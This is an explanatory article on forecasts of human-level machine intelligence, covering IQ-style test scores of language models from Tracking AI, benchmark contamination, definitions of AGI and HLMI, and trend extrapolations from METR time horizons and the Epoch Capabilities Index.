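# Forecasts of when machines will match human cognitive performance: expert surveys, public opinion and machine "IQ"

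## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Researchers have tried to predict when machines will think as well as people for about as long as computers have existed. Forecasts now come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, opinion polls and trend lines through test scores. In the last few years, people have also given IQ tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text. A common claim based on these forecasts and tests is that machines will soon score higher than most people on measures of intelligence, and so will soon match human cognitive performance in general.

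Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI developer, made a strong version of the claim at Davos on 22 January 2026. Brezar (2026) covered the appearance for Euronews in *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance*. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Musk thought there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and no later than 2027. He added that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031. He named no test and did not explain what he meant by "smarter".

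In July, Tracking AI, an independent website that gives language models IQ-style puzzles, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a score of 136. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported the score under a headline that placed the model above 99% of humans. A report the same day on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), relayed an internet user's conclusion, drawn directly from the puzzle score, that for 99% of people this was already artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

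People who argue this way are usually making three statements at once:

- A model outscores most people on some particular test.
- A model can do most cognitive work as well as people can.
- Machines will reach that level by a given date.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A model might solve nearly every puzzle in an IQ test but do a month's bookkeeping badly, or handle most office work but fail at puzzles made of rotating shapes. A forecaster might name the right year for reasons unrelated to tests.

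These claims also need different evidence. Showing that a model outscores most people on a test requires the test, the results of a suitable group of people who took it, and some reason to think the model had not seen the questions before. Anyone who has these can check the claim today. Showing that a model can do most cognitive work requires giving it real jobs as they arise and comparing its results with those of people who do such jobs for a living. ETtoday made the same distinction at the end of its report, where it said that an IQ result mainly reflects abstract reasoning, pattern recognition and logical analysis, and leaves out factual accuracy, the use of tools, planning over long tasks and performance in real workplaces. Nobody can check a forecast date until it arrives. Until then, the forecast rests on a trend that may not continue or on somebody's judgement, and the best evidence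 about judgement is how earlier forecasts turned out.

Inferring from a machine's puzzle score that it can do a job requires assuming that a high score predicts the same thing for a machine as for a person. The University of Sydney (2026) questioned this assumption in an article on AI exams. Someone who does well in a professional exam can probably do the job, because the two abilities tend to go together in people, but they don't necessarily go together in a model. Using the work machines can do today to forecast when they will match people requires a further assumption about how fast they will keep improving.

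The comparison group also changes, from people in general to people who do a particular job. To beat most people on an IQ test, a model needs a score of only 101, one point above the human average. To match people at most cognitive work, it has to keep up with accountants at accounting and translators at translating. The average adult would do badly at nearly all of those jobs, so a model could be better than most people at accounting and still not be good enough to work as an accountant.

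### What an IQ score is

An IQ score ranks a test-taker against a norm group, because a raw total on the test means little by itself. *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* explains that psychologists write many questions, keep the ones that work over many rounds of trials, and then give the finished test to thousands of people, who form the norm group. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* notes that the most commonly used IQ test is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose third edition has six verbal and five nonverbal subtests.

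The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their mean) of 15:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the distance from the human mean in standard deviations. Someone at the mean has z = 0 and an IQ of 100. Publishers scale the results to follow the bell-shaped normal curve, so anyone can turn a score into a percentile, the percentage of people who score lower.

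Take the 136 from July. Rearranging the formula gives z = (136 − 100) / 15 = 2.4. About 99.2% of a normal curve lies below 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a score of 136 stands at about the 99.2nd percentile, and roughly one person in 122 scores higher. The same steps give the rest of the scale:

| IQ score | z | Percentile | People who score higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 50th | 1 in 2 |
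| 115 | 1 | 84th | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 97.7th | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 99.2nd | 1 in 122 |
| 145 | 3 | 99.9th | 1 in 741 |

*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes reversing this calculation by working out how rare a person would have to be to match the machine at some task, then finding the equivalent IQ on the curve.

Press reports often get the conversion slightly wrong. 凤凰网 put the share of people who reach 130 at about 1%, when the curve gives 2.3%. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* equated 136 with beating 98% of people, which corresponds to a score of about 131. The small number of people at the top of the scale is a larger worry. A norm group of 2,000 should include about 16 people above 136 and fewer than three above 145, so the top few points of any very high score depend on a handful of test-takers.

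An IQ score also means little without the name of the test. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in 2025 on a public puzzle test from Mensa Norway. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 136 on the site AI IQ, which derives its figures from results on other AI tests rather than giving models an IQ test, as VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) explains. GPT-5.6 later scored 136 on Tracking AI's unpublished questions. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that OpenAI's models had not improved for more than a year. The kind of question also matters within traditional IQ tests. In *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, Petrova (2026) reported research in which models reasoned very well in words but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles.

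### Benchmarks, human baselines and contamination

Most of the tests that AI developers use are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, meant mainly for comparing AI systems with one another. One well-known example is Humanity's Last Exam. According to the University of Sydney, nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which require graduate-level knowledge in fields from mathematics to the humanities. The organisers tested every question on leading models first and removed any that a model could answer. The low initial scores were therefore partly due to how the organisers chose the questions, and are not a neutral measure of how far machines then lagged behind people.

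A benchmark score can't be compared with human performance without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The group must be stated because members of the public, subject specialists, and specialists given a search engine and several hours will produce very different baselines, and a model can score above one and below another. For Humanity's Last Exam, it is hard to say what the right group would be, since no single person has graduate-level command of all its subjects. The norm group of an IQ test provides an unusually thorough human baseline because it is large enough to show where a score ranks among people, while a typical benchmark gives at most an average human score.

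Either sort of test can be spoiled by contamination, which means that the questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that a person would have to work out. Puzzles that have been on the public internet for years are an obvious risk. Tracking AI therefore runs both a public test and a set of questions that it keeps offline. CryptoSlate reported that o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline set, a fall from the 99th percentile to about the 86th. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could a harder offline set, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

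The problem extends well beyond IQ puzzles. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, notes documented cases across widely used sets of AI tests.

### AGI, HLMI and full automation of labor

Forecasters use several terms for a machine that matches people, and the terms differ in meaning. AGI is the loosest, so a forecast of AGI is of little use without its author's definition. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes how some researchers define AGI by benchmark results and others by how a system works inside or by its effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues take it to mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's founding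 charter.

Two stricter terms come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among authors at leading AI venues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include cost, so a machine that did a lawyer's work perfectly for ten times a lawyer's fee would meet neither.

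Both also require "every", whereas the usual definitions of AGI require only "most". The last few tasks could take a long time to automate, so a system might count as AGI for years before it counted as HLMI. A person who expects AGI in 2030 and a person who expects HLMI in 2050 may therefore not disagree.

In the 2023 survey, the median dates researchers gave for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart, though one might expect the two to arrive together, since an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would help to explain the gap. But the survey defines FAOL by what machines could be built to do, whether or not any employer has adopted them, so slow adoption cannot be the whole explanation.

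### Dates as probabilities

People in AI call their expected date for AGI their "timeline". A careful forecaster gives a probability forecast, which spreads the chances over many years rather than naming a single one. If T is the year in which the milestone arrives, the forecast is a curve F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that it has arrived by year t. The curve never falls, but it need not reach 100%, because the forecaster may allow some chance that the milestone never arrives.

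The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100. Her median is 2045, but one journalist could truthfully write that she thinks it may come by 2030, and another that she gives it a one-in-five chance of not arriving this century. Croxton's (2026) article for the US defence news site Defense One, *'I was seriously wrong'*, has a headline in which experts say that superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) "may arrive as soon as next year". Such wording gives the early end of a forecast without its probability. In one sentence at Davos, Musk said that AI smarter than any human "might" exist by the end of 2026 and expressed no doubt about 2027.

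The median also differs from the single most likely year. The forecasting group AI Futures built its scenario *AI 2027* around the year it thought most likely for AI to automate coding and begin to direct its own progress. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo said at a later revision that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 even when it published the scenario. Both can be true because, when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the year by which the event is more likely than not.

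In surveys, "median" can refer to people as well as to years. If 1,000 researchers each give the year by which they think the milestone is 50% likely, half the answers fall before the median and half after. The median can be 2047 even if hundreds of researchers expect the milestone within ten years and hundreds more expect it next century.

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree widely. Some hold that machines already outscore most people on the tests, so there is nothing left to forecast about scores. Others, including leaders of the foremost AI laboratories, expect AGI within a few years; Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, put the range of these forecasts at one to four years. The median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers put HLMI decades away. Still others deny that scores can show how close machines are to people. One of them is Gabriel Alfour, whose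 essay *There is no IQ for AI* appears in *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* as a counterpoint to that work's own method.

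## The case that machines already outscore most people on IQ tests

The claim that machines already outscore most people on IQ tests rests largely on one website, Tracking AI. Maxim Lott, a television producer, built it at his own expense to record chatbots' political leanings and later added two IQ-style tests. Press reports of a record AI "IQ" usually take the number from his site, so the strength of the claim depends on his testing method.

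### How Tracking AI turns answers into an IQ

Lott's main test comes from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of a society for people who score in the top 2% on IQ tests. Its *IQ Test* has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute time limit. In the example puzzle, eight shapes fill a three-by-three grid with one empty box, and the test-taker chooses which of six shapes belongs there. The puzzles get harder, but every right answer earns one point. Wrong answers aren't penalized, so guessing is better than leaving a puzzle blank. Mensa Norway reports the result as an IQ between 85 and 145 and warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one. On its *IQ testing* page, Mensa Norway suggests using the test as practice for its supervised test.

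In early 2024, Lott gave puzzles of this type to several chatbots as images, and they all failed. But he noticed that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. To test reasoning separately from vision, he described all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw them. ChatGPT-4 took this version twice and averaged 13 right answers, for an IQ of 85. By the time Lott published the results in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Anthropic's new Claude 3 had become the first model to score above 100.

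Several models scored below 85, where Mensa Norway's scale stops. Each question near the bottom of the scale was worth three points, so Lott extended the scale downwards at the same rate. Someone who guesses at random among six shapes on each of the 35 questions gets about 5.83 right on average, which is 7.17 fewer than the 13 needed to score 85. Lott's baseline for guessing is therefore 85 − (3 × 7.17) = 63.5. A model can get this "IQ" just by understanding that it has to pick a letter.

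The rate of three points per question seems to hold all the way up. A perfect paper has 22 more right answers than 13, and 85 + (3 × 22) = 151. This is exactly the highest score possible on the site's version of the test, according to Lott, in *About TrackingAI*. His published figures therefore fit a straight line, although he doesn't state it as a formula:

IQ ≈ 85 + 3(n − 13)

Here n is the average number of right answers. A score of 136 corresponds to 30 right out of 35, and Mensa Norway's maximum of 145 corresponds to 33. Scores above 145 come from extending the scale past the range Mensa Norway reports for people.

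Tracking AI now tests models in two formats, giving "verbal" entries the puzzles as text and "vision" entries the images. Lott tracks the two separately even when the same underlying model takes both. The main score is normally the average of a model's seven most recent runs, or of all its runs if there are fewer. One extra right answer in one of seven runs raises the average by 3/7, or about 0.4, of a point. CryptoSlate complained that the site gave no standard deviation or confidence interval, which makes it hard to tell whether a lead of two or three points means anything. The article also described a prompt that asks models to agree or disagree with statements, but that prompt belongs to the site's political quiz.

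### The offline questions

OpenAI's o1 brought the scores into the news in 2024. It got 25 of the 35 puzzles right, which the line above converts to 121, and the newsletter What's brewing in AI's *o1 has an IQ of ≈120* gave much the same figure. Anyone can take the Mensa Norway test online, so there was a worry that o1 may have seen the questions in training. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that Lott therefore wrote new questions and kept them off the internet. o1 still had a clear lead over the other models on these.

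CryptoSlate reported in April 2025 that the offline set contained 100 pattern-recognition questions. The highest possible score on it is 136. Lott does not publish the questions or the models' answers. The table compares results on the two tests. The first five rows come from CryptoSlate's report and the last from the AI news site AIgazine.

| Model | Mensa Norway | Offline | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
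| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| o1 Pro, text | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro, images | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 | 126 | 10 |

Most models did worse on the unpublished questions, as one would expect if they had seen some of the public ones. GPT-4o fell from slightly below the human average to about the score expected from random guessing on the Mensa test. But o1 Pro scored 11 points higher on the unpublished questions when it worked from images, and prior exposure to the Mensa puzzles can't explain that. The two sets probably differ in how hard the pictures are to read or the puzzles are to solve, so the difference between a model's two scores is only a rough guide to how much it had memorised.

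The offline column is more useful for judging the claim about "most people". Grok-4's score of 126 in that column would put it ahead of about 96% of people.

### The record scores, and why they sometimes fall

These are the main Mensa Norway results in the order in which they appeared:

| Reported | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | ChatGPT-4 | 85 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | just over 100 |
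| Later in 2024 | o1 | about 120 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 |
| June 2025 | o3 | 135 |
| On the model's release | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 |
| Early April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision) and Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 |

The 147 comes from Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*, the 150 from CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* and the joint 145 from Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). All three are press reports of Tracking AI's figures, which change as Lott adds runs.

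The scores in the table dip slightly in April 2026, most likely because the last row is for models working from images, or at least includes one that was. GPT-5.4 Pro's 145 is labelled as a vision score, whereas CryptoSlate's 150 has no such label. Two journalists looking at different charts can name different leaders in the same month.

A model's score also drifts as new runs push old ones out of the average. o3 scored 136 in April 2025 and 135 in June, when Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) ranked 24 models. Seven runs contain about 245 answers, and two or three more mistakes among them are enough to lower the score by one point.

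Comparing scores across the two tests also causes confusion. GPT-5.6 scored 136 in July 2026, the highest possible score on the offline questions, so the result does not show a decline from the 150 scored on the other test. Rounding aside, an average of 136 means that GPT-5.6 got the top score in every run that counted.

### Extending the line

A series of rising scores invites people to draw a line through it. Two researchers in Ljubljana did so. Jaš and Gams (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, took Tracking AI's results for models released between May 2024 and September 2025 and found the top performer for each month. The best Mensa Norway score rose from about 80 to about 140 over the period, and the best offline score from about 70 to about 125. These are gains of nearly four points a month and about three and a half. They then fitted a straight line to each series and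 extended it by twelve months:

| IQ score | Mensa Norway line | Offline line | People who score higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | December 2024 | April 2025 | 50% |
| 120 | June 2025 | November 2025 | 9.12% |
| 140 | November 2025 | June 2026 | 0.38% |
| 145 | – | September 2026 | 0.14% |
| 160 | May 2026 | – | 0.003% |
| 170 | September 2026 | – | 0.00015% |

Jaš and Gams also ran a jump-diffusion model, which comes from the pricing of financial options. It combines a steady drift with random variation and occasional sudden jumps, which suits scores that leap whenever a company releases a much better AI model. They simulated 100 paths for each test and scaled all the movements by 0.5 to keep the estimate conservative. The average path reached about 170 on Mensa Norway and about 154 on the offline test by late 2026. They count this as support for the straight-line projections, but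 the support isn't independent, because both methods extend the same sixteen months of data.

Tracking AI could not show any of the scores projected for September 2026, because its scales stop at 151 for the Mensa Norway test and 136 for the offline test. Up to those limits, the lines were about two months early, a good result for a simple extrapolation made the previous autumn. The Mensa Norway line passes 151 in about February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 150 in early April. The offline line passes 136 in about May, and GPT-5.6 reached that score in July.

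The slope is less convincing. The Mensa Norway line doesn't reach 100 until December 2024, but Lott had already reported Claude 3 above 100 that March and o1 at about 120 later that year. Jaš and Gams name GPT-4 Omni and a vision version of Llama among their early models, so the series may start with models that were reading images badly and end with models that were reading text. The scores reported at the time rise more slowly, from o3's 136 to GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 in a year, or a little over one point a month. Some of that slowdown must come from models nearing the test's maximum score, but it's unclear from the scores how much.

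Jaš and Gams are also inconsistent about what the lines mean. They write that, on the offline estimate, models will have surpassed the cognitive abilities of more than 99.87% of living people by late 2026. A few paragraphs later they warn that talk of AI surpassing human IQ "might be misleading", because a model can do well through pattern recognition without the flexible reasoning the questions are supposed to require. The data support a forecast about puzzle scores, but the paper gives no argument for extending it to cognitive abilities in general.

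### Working out an IQ from rarity

Once models get every puzzle right, a longer test would be one way to keep measuring them. A 2026 LessWrong post described the rarity method, which uses no IQ test and instead bases the score on how few people can match a machine's result.

Mathematics suits the method because its competitions publish results at many levels of difficulty. The lowest level in the post is qualifying for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students:

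1. Count the people who reach the level. About 7,000 American students qualify each year.
2. Divide by the population they come from. About 4.1 million Americans are born in a given year, and 7,000 / 4,100,000 = 0.0017, or roughly 1 in 600.
3. Find the point on the normal curve with that share of people above it. This is about 2.93 standard deviations above the mean.
4. Convert to the IQ scale: 100 + (15 × 2.93) ≈ 144.

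According to the post, o1 reached this level in 2024. The same method gives an IQ of 170 for making the six-person US team at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 177 for a perfect score there, which about one American achieves every two years. In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores under the official grading used for human contestants, so by this method their "math IQ" is at least 177.

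The main advantage is that the scale goes much higher than 151. The olympiad also has new problems every year, so a model can't have memorised the answers. But the method assumes that everyone who doesn't qualify couldn't have, including the many teenagers who have never heard of the AIME. Even if ten times as many students could have qualified with some training, about 1 in 59 would reach that level, and the equivalent IQ would fall only from 144 to 132.

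The choice of skill matters far more. o1 gets an IQ of 144 from the AIME and about 120 from Lott's puzzles, and the method provides no way to choose between them. The same method applied to long multiplication would rank a pocket calculator above every living person. The post does call its result a "math IQ", which is a narrower claim than a general IQ.

The IQ scale also has an upper limit of about 195, because in a world of about eight billion people the rarest possible human ability is one in eight billion. Above that, there is no person to compare the machine with, and the post's author expects to be "flying truly blind".

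### Why the scores are hard to dismiss

Some proponents draw a broad conclusion from these scores. Lott, as the commentator Cremieux summarizes him in *nonhuman intelligence*, reasons that AIs have human-level IQs and are advancing rapidly, so people will soon carry human-level or better machine intelligences in their pockets. The claim that models outscore most people on these puzzles is much narrower and much easier to defend. Even if prior exposure to the questions inflated GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 150 by 31 points, the largest difference between the two tests in the table above, its score would still be 119, higher than roughly 90% of people.

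Proponents can cite the offline results instead of relying on that kind of discounting. AIgazine reported the first offline score at Mensa's entry level and said that the best model two years earlier had scored 92. A model can't recite answers to questions it has never seen, but CryptoSlate noted that the people behind Tracking AI accept that indirect exposure is possible, and that models may have got used to the format. Lott also has to send the questions to a company's servers each time he tests a model that runs there. Even so, it would take a great deal of leakage to inflate a score from 100 to 136.

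Improvement across so many models also supports their case. In April 2026, Pulse listed models from OpenAI and xAI at 145, one from Google at 141 and one from Meta slightly lower. If a single company had trained its model on Mensa puzzles, that model would stand out from the rest, so a rise across several rival companies makes deliberate cheating a poor explanation. Accidental exposure is harder to rule out, because all of these companies train on much the same public internet, and the public test could have become easier for all their models at once. Jaš and Gams suspected something like this because older models compared well with newer ones on the Mensa puzzles but not on the offline ones.

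The improvement in vision answers an older complaint. When Lott turned the puzzles into words, he arguably did part of the work for the models, because much of the difficulty for a person lies in noticing which features of a shape matter. The complaint had some merit in April 2025, when o1 Pro scored 122 from text and 86 from the images. In June, Voronoi found that the ten highest-ranked models were all text-only. By April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro was scoring 145 from the images, and Lott now says in *Frequently Asked Questions* that his front page focuses on vision results.

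Interest in comparing models with human norms extends beyond a self-funded website. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Google researchers Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) set out to make this comparison for successive models using the methods of psychological testing. Their title describes the models' progress as uneven, so a single number would be a poor summary of the results.

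The final argument is that the IQ scores agree with other evidence, such as the olympiad results. CryptoSlate made the same point about GPT-5.4, for which OpenAI reported record results on professional work and better-than-human results at operating a computer. It argued that a cluster of gains is much harder to explain away than one odd score. This is a fair reply to the claim that the models have only learned to do Mensa puzzles. The agreement is weaker evidence that all the tests measure one underlying ability, because newer models tend to be better at most things, so scores for separate skills would rise together anyway.

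## The case from benchmark trends that human-level performance is near

IQ-style puzzle scores have a ceiling and don't measure the ability to do a job, so forecasters who want a date for human-level performance usually extend other trends. They argue that scores on hard tests have risen quickly and fairly regularly for years, even as companies changed how they build models, and they see nothing about to stop the rise. If it continues, the scores will reach the human level within a few years.

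To get a date out of a trend, a forecaster has to:

1. Choose a measure that works for old, weak models as well as new, strong ones.
2. Fit a curve to the best scores so far.
3. Choose a threshold, meaning the score that will count as human level.
4. Extend the curve until it crosses the threshold, and read off the date.
5. Put a range around the date to allow for errors in the scores and doubts about the curve.

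Fitting and extending a curve is easy. Forecasters differ much more over which measure to use and where to put the threshold.

The obvious measure is the percentage score on one hard benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder explains that this test puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments with no instructions or goals, so the model must work everything out by trial and error. People can solve all the environments, so 100% is a natural threshold for human-level performance. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% around the launch in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

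A straight line through the March and July scores rises about 7.4 points a month, reaching about 40% in early September and 100% in May 2027. Astra scored well above that forecast. It also scored 99.9% on the same day when the foundation let it use OpenAI's own features for managing its working memory. Whether a model has reached the human level on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends partly on the software around it.

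A single benchmark also stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. The replacement is harder and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so the trend line has to start again. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of models in 2035, because nobody has yet written a test hard enough for them.

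### METR's time horizon

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, dealt with this problem by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR first times people on each task, then has the model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

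P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. A model with a 16-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 16 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

The tasks come mostly from software work. Second Thoughts describes the three sets of tasks that METR combined. The shortest tasks are 66 single steps that take a developer between one and 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. This range let METR put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as a 2025 model that could write complex programs. METR (2026) has since enlarged the collection from 170 to 228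 tasks.

These are some of METR's results:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The GPT-5 figure predates a correction in March 2026 that lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. The last row is a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

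METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold each year. In January 2026 it found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four months, which means eightfold growth each year. The estimate depends heavily on the starting year, and a later start leaves fewer models to fit. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, reads the chart as two trends, with a faster one replacing a slower one during 2024.

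Fox also gives the strongest reply to doubts about the latest measurements. He argues that it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16 if the horizon keeps doubling, so policymakers should watch how fast it is growing.

### From 16 hours to a working month

METR's researchers often use one working month as their threshold. 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, reported that METR's Megan Kinniment counts a month as 167 hours of work, and that AI models would reach this threshold at 50% reliability by early 2030 if the seven-month doubling trend continued.

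If the horizon doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from H₀ to H₁ is:

months = d × log₂(H₁ / H₀)

If the horizon was 16 hours in mid-March 2026, it must double 3.38 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long. With a four-month doubling time, that would take 13.5 months, until around the start of May 2027. With a seven-month doubling time, it would take 23.7 months, until early March 2028. Even the slower date is almost two years earlier than the one Kinniment gave in 2025, because horizons have since grown faster than the old trend.

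The calculation supports Fox's point about the starting value. Starting from 12 hours would delay the date by only 1.7 months at the faster rate and 2.9 months at the slower one. But the date is much more sensitive to the threshold:

| Threshold | Hours | Doublings from 16 hours | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working week | 40 | 1.3 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
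| Working month | 167 | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working year | 2,004 | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 40-year career | 80,160 | 12.3 | April 2030 | May 2033 |

Someone who thinks human-level AI must handle a year-long project, and expects slow growth, would forecast the same month for its arrival as someone who requires a whole career's work and expects fast growth. The data give no basis for choosing between these thresholds. A month of work is enough for a substantial project, but many jobs depend on what a person has learned over years.

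The forecast dates also depend on the success rate required. Few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got half of the monthly accounts wrong. If a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, reaching a working month at 80% would take another 2.3 doublings, which moves the dates to February 2028 and July 2029. Requiring 99% success would make them later still. Time horizons also leave out cost, which the definition of HLMI includes. METR has since proposed a separate "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as a way to work out when AI agents become more expensive than people.

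An error in the doubling time has a larger effect on longer forecasts. If the true doubling time is one month longer than expected, the date when the horizon reaches a working month slips by 3.4 months, and the date when it reaches a career slips by just over a year. The forecast is also hard to check along the way. On the four-month trend, the horizon should have passed a working week in August 2026, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure a horizon that long.

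Second Thoughts warned in 2025 that people were misreading METR's trend as proof that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the original study offered little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since accelerated, but using it to forecast AGI still requires an argument connecting long software tasks to the rest of human work.

### Whether progress is speeding up

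All the dates given so far assume a constant doubling time. Some forecasters expect it to keep shrinking, because AI systems now help build their successors.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, helps to test this more broadly by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. A model gains more from doing well on hard benchmarks than on easy ones, and the overlap between tests lets Epoch compare models that didn't all take the same set. According to Epoch, the highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about nine points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and nearly 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. The index is mainly useful in forecasting for measuring the pace of progress. It doesn't define a human-level score, so extending its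 trend does not give a date for matching people.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI capability. The researchers fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises ever faster and would become infinite at a finite date. They then compared how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

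That explanation is consistent with either a one-time increase in the rate of progress or continuous acceleration. A new technique may raise the rate once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could raise it repeatedly. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell which was happening. Mythos might have been ahead of the trend, but it was one model, and the jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute (the processing power used to train a model).

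### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Much stronger evidence came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's unpublished data and interviewing around 15 of its employees. They thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks "at around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

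The published calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, which answers one of Todd's doubts. It also found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

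METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the researchers mainly use models as assistants and that the models contribute little fully autonomously. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not speed up the company by the same amount.

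The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.1 to 2.9 times under alternative methods, and at 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The 1.4 figure may be a better guide to AI progress in general, although a single company could build the first machine to match people. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

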